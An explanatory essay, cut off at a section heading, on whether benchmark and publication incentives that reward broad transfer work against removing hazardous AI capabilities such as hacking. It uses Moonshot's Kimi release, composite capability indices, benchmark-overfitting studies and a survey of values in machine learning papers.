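# Do research incentives that reward broad transfer work against restricting hazardous AI capabilities?

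## What is the supposed conflict?

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire abilities from data, have long valued models that keep working outside the material they learned from. AI safety policy often aims for the reverse in a few areas, so that a model cannot help anyone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, for example, however capable it is elsewhere. The supposed conflict is that research careers reward breadth, through conference acceptances, citations, rankings, prizes, jobs and funding ("credit" for short), and so discourage work on restricting dangerous abilities. Whether they do depends partly on how credit works and partly on how abilities are connected inside a model.

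Moonshot AI's release of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 illustrates the problem. The Chinese developer planned to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download to run and modify it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but kept the general coding material. It did not want a freely downloadable model to advance the state of the art in hacking. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version that kept the data. The drop put the released model behind an open model from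 its rival DeepSeek.

As far as one can tell, Moonshot gained nothing in the rankings by doing this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks models publicly by their scores on one or more benchmarks, and some leaderboards combine many benchmarks into one composite score. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* leads with results on fourteen evaluations in coding, science and knowledge work. It dwells on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on which the model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The same test carries a tenth of the weight in a well-known composite score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes that index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equal categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. A model that gets better at coding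 moves up the index, but deleting a hacking skill at best leaves its score unchanged, because none of the nine evaluations gives points for lacking a skill.

The deletion would barely change a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. The index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to *Domain-specific ECI* by Epoch AI, the research group that produces it. A separate Cyber ECI adds 34 more cybersecurity benchmarks, but it gives higher scores to more capable models, so the deletion would simply lower a model's score.

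Some rankings do reward restraint. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, partly based on refusals, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Moonshot's deletion instead reduced what the model knew, and a model can know less without refusing more often.

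### What "generalisation" can mean

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for success outside the training material. The word covers at least three things, which are easy to confuse in the argument about incentives.

The most modest kind of transfer is success on new examples of the same task. For example, a program learns from ten thousand labelled photographs and then has to label a thousand more from the same collection. If it labels them correctly, it has learned something about the task and has not just memorised the answers. No one in this dispute has an obvious reason to object to that.

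The next case is the same task under changed conditions. The labels stay the same, but the photographs come from another collection, with different cameras and backgrounds. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, compare methods on one such pair of image collections, CIFAR and STL.

The most ambitious meaning of broad transfer is success on new tasks. For example, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, found that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised the model's scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two text exams of academic knowledge.

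From here on, "transfer" means good performance on tasks or data that nobody specifically trained the model for. This includes performance on the text exams and the photographs from another collection, but not on new examples from the collection the model was trained on.

Generality is a different property. It is the breadth of tasks on which a model performs well, however it came to do so. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluation should be based on generality rather than the vaguer idea of intelligence. They define generality as expected performance across a range of tasks, which is the average of f(t), where t is a task drawn from some mix Q and f(t) is the model's score on that task, between 0 and 1. They distinguish this from generalisation in the learning-theory sense. A model may be general because it transfers well, or because its developer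 trained it directly on the whole range of tasks. Moonshot AI writes that it ran K3.1 Pro's reinforcement learning jointly across hundreds of domains, so a good deal of that model's breadth may come from direct practice. Leaderboard scores don't show how much of a model's breadth comes from transfer and how much from direct training.

The definition also implies that deleting a capability cannot raise a model's generality, because lower performance on one task either reduces the average over tasks or leaves it unchanged. Suppose hacking makes up 2 per cent of the mix, and a developer cuts the model's success there from 0.9 to 0.1. Generality drops by 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016. If hacking has no weight in the mix, generality does not change.

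Research on non-transfer (a deliberate failure to perform in a specified domain while performance elsewhere holds up) starts from a different sum. Hong and colleagues give the basic training objective, which in simplified form is to minimise

L(source) − λ · L(target)

where L(source) is the model's error in the domain where it should work, L(target) is its error in the domain where it should fail, and λ sets how much the failure counts. Because of the minus sign, mistakes in the target domain improve the result. A ranking on that formula, with a large enough λ, would have put Moonshot's released model above the uncut version, so long as its coding held up.

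However, this literature is only a limited guide to restricting hazardous AI capabilities. Most of the methods that Hong and colleagues survey classify images, and most assume the same set of labels in the source and target domains, so they usually block a model from doing the same task under changed conditions. Policy requires separating different tasks, such as writing exploits and writing software, which is considerably harder.

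### Two forms of containment

A hazardous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause severe harm. Containment is any measure that keeps a specified hazardous capability out of a model or out of its users' reach. Keeping a capability out of a model is quite a different practice from keeping it out of users' reach.

Removal means that the developer leaves material out of training, as Moonshot did, or alters the weights afterwards. Access limits leave the ability in the model but restrict who may use it or which requests it answers. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was a major advance in writing exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In biology, it is more common to restrict the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have acknowledged that their most powerful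 models might give substantial help to extremists who want a biological weapon, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Their case for safety rests on classifiers, programs that screen a model's output and block the dangerous parts, and on security good enough to stop extremists from stealing the weights.

Limiting access to an ability has the advantage that some people can still use it. A security team can search its own software for flaws with a model that the public cannot reach. Removing the ability takes it from defenders as well as attackers, and Moonshot itself maintains that open models help organisations inspect old code that nobody else looks at.

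Access limits only work while someone controls the model, though, and a developer gives up that control by publishing the weights. AsiaOne notes that a developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread, and Constantin adds that nobody can recall them. Preventing misuse of open-weight models therefore depends mostly on removing hazardous capabilities. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, but can still give the model dangerous information through a search tool or a document, and the model may well be able to use it.

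### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for a conflict comes down to four claims.

1. Credit in AI research goes to transfer.
2. The transfer that earns credit brings hazardous capabilities with it.
3. Restricting those capabilities requires limiting transfer.
4. Work that limits transfer earns less credit than work that extends it.

If all these claims hold, a researcher who follows the rewards will tend to add to hazardous capabilities and neglect ways to restrict them. The argument needs "transfer" to mean the same thing in every claim. Someone who supports the first claim with evidence about new test photographs, and the third with evidence about models that learn hacking from ordinary programming, is using the word in two different senses.

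The argument claims that research credit goes to transfer. This would be false if specialised work won acceptance, citations and prizes as readily as broad work of the same quality, or if a survey of the values that machine learning papers appeal to found little interest in generalisation. Hong and colleagues write that researchers have mostly tried to improve generalisation and have given limited attention to regulating it. That supports the claim, but it is the opening remark of a survey about regulating generalisation, and it is backed by citations without a count of papers. The claim may also be slightly wrong, because credit may go to generality however a developer achieves it. The argument would then still hold, but less strongly, because a developer who achieves generality by training on each task can leave out hazardous ones.

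The claim that hazardous capabilities come along with rewarded transfer is about models, not researchers' careers. It would be false if models could climb the general rankings while their hazardous abilities stayed flat, or if those abilities came entirely from hazardous training material. The evidence from K3.1 Pro is mixed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account, in which the model's hacking ability rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. But Moonshot traced the rise to security content in its data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which looks more like unplanned practice than transfer. The better evidence for the claim is that the released model still far outperformed its predecessor on the hacking test after the company removed both, though the filter may simply have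 missed some of the material.

The claim that restriction requires limiting transfer matters if removing one ability weakens others, so that a developer who removes hacking also loses some ordinary programming ability. It is trivial if it means only that a model that cannot write exploits has stopped performing in that domain. The stronger claim would be false if access limits held well enough that developers could leave the model unchanged, or if developers could remove hacking without weakening programming. There is some evidence for such a removal method. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that models trained on filtered data from the start resist later attempts to retrain the ability far more strongly than models patched after training, without performing worse on unrelated tasks. That result may not extend to programming, which is closely related to hacking,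 and the framework also says that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

Testing the claim that limiting transfer earns less credit requires comparing papers on removing capabilities with papers of similar quality on new capabilities. The claim would be false if the removal papers did as well in acceptance, citations and funding, or if the leaderboards that developers care about began to give points for containment. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis is a step in that direction for refusals, but there is no equivalent for developers who delete an ability outright.

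### Three answers

Some people think the conflict is real. They expect that as long as broad transfer earns the credit, researchers will keep producing hazardous capabilities as a by-product and too few will work on removing them.

Others see no conflict, because restriction happens at deployment. Researchers can make a model as general as they like, and the company that runs it decides who can use it and which answers it returns. On this view, Moonshot had to choose between breadth and safety only because it was about to release the weights publicly.

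A third answer is that academic credit matters little beside markets, since companies build what customers will pay for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between top models as shrinking and competitive pressure as moving toward cost, reliability and practical usefulness, though it does not claim that academic credit matters little.

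## How do benchmarks and leaderboards reward transfer?

Public benchmarks are the easiest place to check the claim that AI research rewards transfer, because anyone can read their scoring rules. Since 2010, those rules have shifted from rewarding teams for doing one task well to rewarding them for doing well on many tasks at once, preferably including some they never trained their models to do.

### From one dataset to unfamiliar puzzles

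In the early 2010s the best-known contest in computer vision used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Contestants trained programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then used them to label other pictures. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a neural network whose five best guesses missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The contest did not require transfer, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. Transfer gained recognition later, when other researchers found that networks trained on ImageNet were good starting points for different vision tasks.

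GLUE, which Alex Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards breadth by ranking models on their average score across nine tests of English comprehension, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Teams could train on each task separately, so a high average showed generality but not necessarily transfer. However, some training sets were tiny (one had fewer than 700 examples), which favoured models that could use what they had learned from other data. Models passed the human baseline in 2019, and the organisers released a harder suite, SuperGLUE.

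Researchers then dropped the task-specific training. In 2019, OpenAI tested GPT-2 on eight language-modelling datasets that it had not trained the model on, and GPT-2 set records on seven. A year later, the company tested GPT-3 by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues then used this method in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Dhar and colleagues note that later suites such as BIG-bench and HELM also prioritise competence across domains.

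Public exams are an unreliable test of transfer because their questions end up in the web text that developers train on, and developers can also practise on similar questions. François Chollet designed the ARC benchmark, published in 2019, with these problems in mind. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of the original version. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. They report the best AI scores only on tasks that they have not released to the public.

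The current version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade turn-based environments with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so an AI agent has to explore each one to find out what counts as winning. Every frontier model scored below 1 per cent at the launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent by early September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the results of 4 December, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent under the organisers' standard test conditions. A successor, ARC-AGI-4, should follow in early 2027.

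ARC Prize offered 2 million dollars in 2026, split between the two versions of the test and a prize for papers. Entrants run their systems without internet access, which rules out commercial models reached over a network, and they must release their code under a permissive licence before they receive an official private score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that the target on ARC-AGI-2 was 85 per cent on the private tasks, and that the grand prize would go to the top score because 2026 was the contest's last year with that version. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, as Faisal reports; the winning score a year earlier was 24.03 per cent. Four teams passed 85 per cent and shared a bonus of 150,000 dollars. On ARC-AGI-3 the best entry scored 72.56 per cent, so nobody won the 700,000 dollars that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* sets aside for a perfect score, which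 rolls over to the next contest.

Good benchmark results can bring recognition as well as money. According to ARC Prize (2025), OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI results on their model cards, the documents that accompany a release. These companies don't need the prize money, so they evidently think customers and colleagues care how well their models do on unfamiliar kinds of puzzles.

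### How a composite score works

Most readers of leaderboards want one number. The simplest way to produce one is to average the test scores, as GLUE does. But averages don't compare models well when the models were evaluated on different tests, or when older tests are so easy that every new model scores near 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve both problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They compare it to chess ratings, which can place players and puzzles on the same scale. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B link all three tests. With enough such links, researchers can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The original paper used 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, up from an earlier figure of 41, and covers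 264 models.

Before calculating the index, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores zero. On a four-option exam, for example, guessing would score 25 per cent, so a raw score of 40 per cent becomes 20, because 40 is a fifth of the way from 25 to 100. Epoch AI also adjusts for known errors in a test. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had faults in 43 per cent of the problems in its three lower tiers, so the highest possible score was 57 per cent, which Epoch AI counts as full marks. When a model has several results on one benchmark, for instance from different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI uses the best.

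Then comes the statistical part. Every model has an unknown capability C. Every benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and an unknown slope α, which measures how sharply scores rise as models get better. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. A model well above a test's difficulty should score close to 100 per cent and a model well below it close to zero, so the test separates models only in the range between. A steeper slope makes that range narrower. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index value of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on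 WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best explain all the scores, allowing for some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The original paper used least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single value. The last step rescales the results so that GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent to enter the index.

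All of this assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say it cannot, but adopt the assumption for simplicity. Still, benchmarks tend to rank models alike, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's data. The index also predicted the length of software tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.62 for the median single benchmark. But a single number misses some differences between models. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding test and worse on GeoBench, a multimodal test, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

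The index is meant to measure a broad underlying ability, somewhat like an IQ test, so Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field.

### What a removal does to the score

When a composite score is a plain average, restricting a hazardous capability that one of the tests measures lowers the composite. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model averages 80 on ten equally weighted tests, one of which measures hacking. Its developer removes some of the hacking ability. This lowers the score on that test by 9.5 points (the gap that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro) and leaves the other nine scores unchanged. The average falls by 0.95 points, to 79.05, even though the developer followed safety policy exactly and caused no side effects.

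Removing more of the hacking capability would lower the composite score further. Cutting the hacking score from 90.5 to zero would take 9.05 points off the composite, enough to badly hurt a model's rank on a competitive leaderboard.

Leaving the hacking test out of the index eliminates the penalty for removing hacking ability only if the removal doesn't affect other skills. Suppose it also makes the model slightly worse at related legitimate work, so that it loses 4 points on a debugging test and 2 on a system administration test. The hacking loss no longer counts, but the index still falls by 0.6.

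| Illustrative case | Change on the ten tests | Composite | Points earned for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | None | 80.00 | 0 |
| Hacking test included, no side effects | −9.5 on hacking | 79.05 | 0 |
| Hacking test left out, no side effects | None | 80.00 | 0 |
| Hacking test left out, related skills suffer | −4 on debugging, −2 on administration | 79.40 | 0 |

At best, removing a hazardous capability leaves the developer's score unchanged. In the bottom row, a leaderboard reader would see a model that is slightly poor at debugging and couldn't tell whether the cause was a safety measure or a mediocre training run. Terminal-Bench makes up a tenth of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so a removal that lowered a model's Terminal-Bench score by 3 points would lower its index score by 0.3 points, regardless of any security benefit.

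Like an average, the ECI falls when a model scores lower on a single benchmark. A model that gets 50 per cent on each of ten identical benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, has a capability of 150. If one of its results drops by 9.5 points, a simple least-squares fit gives about 149.6. This small loss equals roughly ten days of progress at the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated for the best models. However, the top ten models in their paper were on average only about two weeks of progress apart, so losing ten days could move a developer down a place in the ranking.

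Hacking ability counts slightly towards a model's ECI score, because two of the 59 benchmarks on Epoch AI's list, ExploitBench and Cybench, test it. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it, compared with 78.5 per cent for the company's previous model. A general capability index that includes such a test directly rewards an ability that policymakers would like to restrict.

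OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards it applies to the public product. A developer that relies on access limits can turn them off for an evaluation and publish the full score, but one that has removed the ability from its model can't restore it for the test. So the scoring rules discourage removal more than access limits, and open-weight models depend on removal.

A developer could remove a model's hacking ability and avoid a penalty from Cybench by not reporting the result. Epoch AI takes its Cybench results from developers' own reports, and the formula ignores tests that a model has not taken. But the developer would also earn no credit from Cybench, and the public would know less about the model.

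### Generality as the thing to measure

Dhar and colleagues give a principled reason for wanting something like a composite score. They criticize treating tests such as ARC as measures of intelligence. They plot models' results on ARC-AGI against their results on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and find that a model with a higher ARC score does not always please users more. Models that did well on ARC also did not reliably do well on question answering, extracting information from text or coding.

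Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions that are usually made together. Generality is the view that a system should do well across a range of tasks. Stability is the view that some fixed set of tasks can represent that range. Realism is the view that a single inner property, intelligence, explains the results. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for the whole range and gets a robot that copes with all three games. Another assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and finds that the three games place conflicting demands on the design. They conclude that evaluation needs generality but not the other two assumptions.

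The parable proves less than intended because it stipulates each robot's result. The mathematical argument is better. If tasks are drawn at random from some environment, testing a model on n tasks instead of one narrows the possible gap between its measured and true average performance by a factor of about √n. Sixteen tasks therefore give a bound about four times as tight as one. This is a good reason to test broadly, but it depends on random sampling. Leaderboards use a published list of tasks, which developers see before they train, rather than a random sample.

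Dhar and colleagues also notice that an average can hide a lot. Two models with the same mean are not equivalent if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails only on easy ones. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty h, plot the success rate ψ(h) at each level, and measure how widely success spreads along that curve. The spread S comes from

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty at which the model succeeds, and they define generality as 1/S. A model that handles everything up to some level and then fails cleanly is more general, on this measure, than one with scattered successes. The formula needs care, however. Halve the success rate at every level of difficulty and S² halves too, so measured generality rises by about 41 per cent although the model has become worse at everything. It makes sense only next to a measure of how much the model can do.

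The curve also sorts tasks by difficulty, not by subject. A model that fails at easy hacking tasks because its developer removed the ability would look as erratic as one that fails at easy tasks for no reason. Anyone who follows Dhar and colleagues' advice exactly will treat the deliberate gap as a defect. Dhar and colleagues were not writing about safety, so it would be unfair to expect them to have allowed for such gaps.

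They ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks but leave open who chooses it, and that choice affects whose needs the sample represents. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 votes on 53 models from LMArena and found that programming and software development made up about 30 per cent of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and in 79 per cent of those cases the user still declared one answer the winner. The models' rankings also changed with the type of prompt. LMArena's overall ranking covers many subjects, but the mix depends on who happens to use the site, and those users skew towards developers.

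The incentive argument's claim that "credit goes to generality" is therefore true only for a particular mixture of tasks. If the mixture includes hacking, the ranking rewards it; otherwise, the ranking rewards whatever legitimate skills are closely related to hacking.

### Do high scores show transfer?

So far, the scoring rules support the claim that benchmarks and leaderboards reward broad ability. They are weaker evidence that transfer is rewarded, because we can't tell from a score how the model achieved it.

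In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) uses the term "transferability assumption" for the usually unstated assumption that good performance on a benchmark justifies attributing the wider capability to a model. The term refers to an inference that people make, not to anything a model does. Once researchers accept this inference, he argues, they optimise for the test, and the test gradually comes to define the capability, until "reasoning", for example, means whatever reasoning benchmarks detect. This goes further than the familiar complaint that a measure stops being useful when people aim at it, because that complaint assumes that the meaning of the capability stays fixed.

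Kalaitzidis's remedy is to start with the claimed ability, work out what mechanism it would require, and ask whether a system without that mechanism could pass the test. If it could, passing the test is not evidence of the ability. His argument is conceptual, with one worked example (a proposal for machines that learn autonomously) and no experiments. He says it would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his method. The ECI's success in predicting METR's task lengths shows that benchmark scores carry information about other tests, but nobody has run the comparison he asks for.

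In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, an August 2026 paper largely from the software company JetBrains, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues asked whether models tuned for one coding benchmark get better at coding in general. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects and checks whether its changes pass the project's tests. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46 per cent of these tasks.

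SWE-bench draws heavily on Django, so if training for it teaches general programming, it should at least help with other work on Django. To test this, the researchers built three kinds of task from a 2022 version of Django's code: writing the body of a function from its description, finishing a half-written function, and finding and repairing a function that someone had broken. Each kind had 359 test cases. They kept related classes on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a model could not learn an answer from a related class. For a more distant comparison, they added 341 self-contained puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

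They then tested seven publicly released models whose makers had tuned them on this kind of issue-fixing, and compared each with the model it started from. All seven scored higher on SWE-bench, by 13.4 to 33.2 points. On the other four tests, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10. DeepSWE-Preview improved on three of the four tests, and no other model improved on more than two. Four models got worse on at least three tests (the paper's text says five, but its table shows four).

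| Tuned model | SWE-bench | Writing functions | Finishing functions | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
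| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

In the repair column, six of the seven models got worse at fixing broken code in Django, even though that task is about as close to SWE-bench as another task can be. Shibaev and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which they tuned two models on each of the three Django tasks in turn. The models always improved at the task they were tuned on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points, but on the other tests their scores fell 13 times and rose 5 times.

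These results have several limits. With 359 cases, differences of two or three points could be chance. The largest drops came partly from models that had stopped following the required answer format, which is a kind of failure but not a loss of programming knowledge. The test also removed the tools and step-by-step workflow that the models had trained with, so it may understate what they learned. The models are also small by current standards, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Shibaev and colleagues say that the largest developers usually report gains across many kinds of benchmark, which is better evidence of real improvement, and that stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on most tasks.

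Within those limits, the result weakens one step in the argument that research incentives conflict with restricting hazardous capabilities. If researchers can earn credit by training a model narrowly for a popular test, the model need not gain hazardous abilities, because such training does not carry over even to closely related legitimate ones. The credit in such cases comes from claiming breadth. Shibaev and colleagues describe how the makers of Qwen3-Coder reported eight coding results, five of them on tasks similar to SWE-bench, and summed them up as exceptional performance in coding. An outside blog then took the model's SWE-bench score as a sign that Chinese models were winning.

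Even ARC, which uses hidden tasks, is an imperfect measure of transfer. *ARC Prize 2026* mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model of late 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6 per cent, though the two results come from separate leaderboards and are only loosely comparable. The small model solved puzzles that were new to it, but it is clearly not a general assistant and may well be unable to do anything except solve this kind of puzzle.

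*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much engineering a high score can involve. The system scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It did adapt to something new, since it did not train on the test games and each agent worked out a game's rules by experiment and wrote what it had learned into files. But Frieder also compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to fit the contest's hardware and, for one selected entry in each track, used weights tuned by reinforcement learning. He credits the result to the combination of many such choices rather than to any single component.

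Test conditions can also hide ability. In July OpenAI found that a model's ARC-AGI-3 scores tripled with two settings that let it retain its earlier reasoning and condense a long history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent under the standard conditions and 100 per cent with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next. Anyone who wants to reward transfer has to decide which score to use.

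Shibaev and colleagues call for better evidence of transfer. They want broad suites of tasks for research on smaller models, open-ended trials for the most capable ones, and papers that state which abilities carry over to other tasks. They would also like funders and conferences to reward the upkeep of benchmarks, which is laborious and currently earns little credit. They prefer a profile of results to a single number, and a profile would at least make a deliberate gap in a model's abilities visible. But if the field took their advice, developers would no longer benefit from narrow tuning and would benefit more from real breadth. A developer who had removed a model's ability to write exploits would also face more tests of related abilities, on which the removal could lower its scores.

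## Do publication rules and peer review favour general and open results?

A high place on a leaderboard helps a company sell its model, but researchers' careers depend more on papers. In machine learning, the papers that count most appear at a few annual conferences, such as NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). If the researchers who review submissions prefer general methods, or if the conferences require authors to publish all their data, work on containment may earn less credit even though nobody set out to discourage it. NeurIPS rules explicitly require open data, with few exceptions. It is harder to establish whether reviewers prefer general methods.

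### Values in highly cited papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what the field values. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Going line by line, they recorded each property of the work that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them. After more than 3,500 sentences, they had identified 59 values.

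Performance came up in 96 per cent of the papers and generalisation in 89 per cent, followed by building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues also graded how the papers justified their projects. They found that 68 per cent mentioned no societal need and 17 per cent mentioned one without explaining how the project would meet it. Only 15 per cent explained the connection, including 4 per cent of all the papers that did so rigorously. One paper discussed how the work might do harm and another mentioned the possibility. The other 98 did neither, though some dealt with face-swapping or identifying people in images.

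The figure for generalisation is weaker support than it appears for the claim that research earns credit for transfer, because it covers too much. Birhane and colleagues counted claims of good performance on a range of samples, datasets, domains, tasks or applications, so a paper could qualify by doing well on new examples of the task it was built for. One of the example sentences they print is about very large networks working well even with 50,000 training examples, and another is about a method that can also solve a second kind of regression problem. Neither example shows broad transfer.

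The sample also lacks a comparison group, since every paper in it had been accepted and was highly cited. If 89 per cent of rejected papers also claimed to generalise, the claim would not have improved a paper's chances of acceptance, but the study's results would have been the same. Birhane and colleagues chose successful papers on purpose, because such papers influence others and because authors write to win over reviewers. That is a fair reason to think the papers show what authors believe reviewers want, but it doesn't show what reviewers reward.

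The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two people annotated 40 of the papers and agreed 87 per cent of the time about which values were present, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect). They agreed much more closely on which values were most common, so the high rank of generalisation is probably reliable. But the newest papers date from 2019, before GPT-3 and before NeurIPS first asked authors to write about harms.

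Nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer papers with the same method. The closest follow-up is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* by Jiang, August and colleagues (2025). They searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for keywords linked to ten values. Computer vision stood out for performance, generalisability and novelty, while computer architecture and operating systems stood out for efficiency and performance. The earlier study lacked this comparison, which suggests that the interest in generalising is not just a writing convention shared across computing. However, Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches favour values that are easy to spot. Jiang and colleagues also left to future work whether any of these values go with more citations, which is the evidence most needed for the argument about incentives.

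### Room for negative results

Birhane and colleagues also complained that highly cited papers emphasised technical novelty and seldom criticised existing datasets or goals. If reviewers wanted only new methods that beat old ones, a careful study of what a model can no longer do would be hard to publish.

NeurIPS has made room for such studies. For 2026 it renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track the Evaluations and Datasets track and widened its scope. NeurIPS (2026) announced that a submission need not "beat a baseline". Its call for papers invites negative results, audits of earlier evaluations and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. It tells reviewers that exposing a failure counts as a form of originality. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers.

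This ought to help research on containment. A paper showing that a little retraining restores a deleted ability, or that composite scores penalise deliberate gaps, would fit the call without setting any record. The main track also accepts negative results, although the bar for them is high according to the NeurIPS handbook. The written rules therefore cast doubt on the claim that limiting transfer earns less credit, at least for papers whose contribution is a measurement, but reviewers may apply the rules in their own way. Decisions for 2026 were due on 24 September, so someone could now compare acceptance rates for containment papers and other papers.

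### A test that nobody should publish

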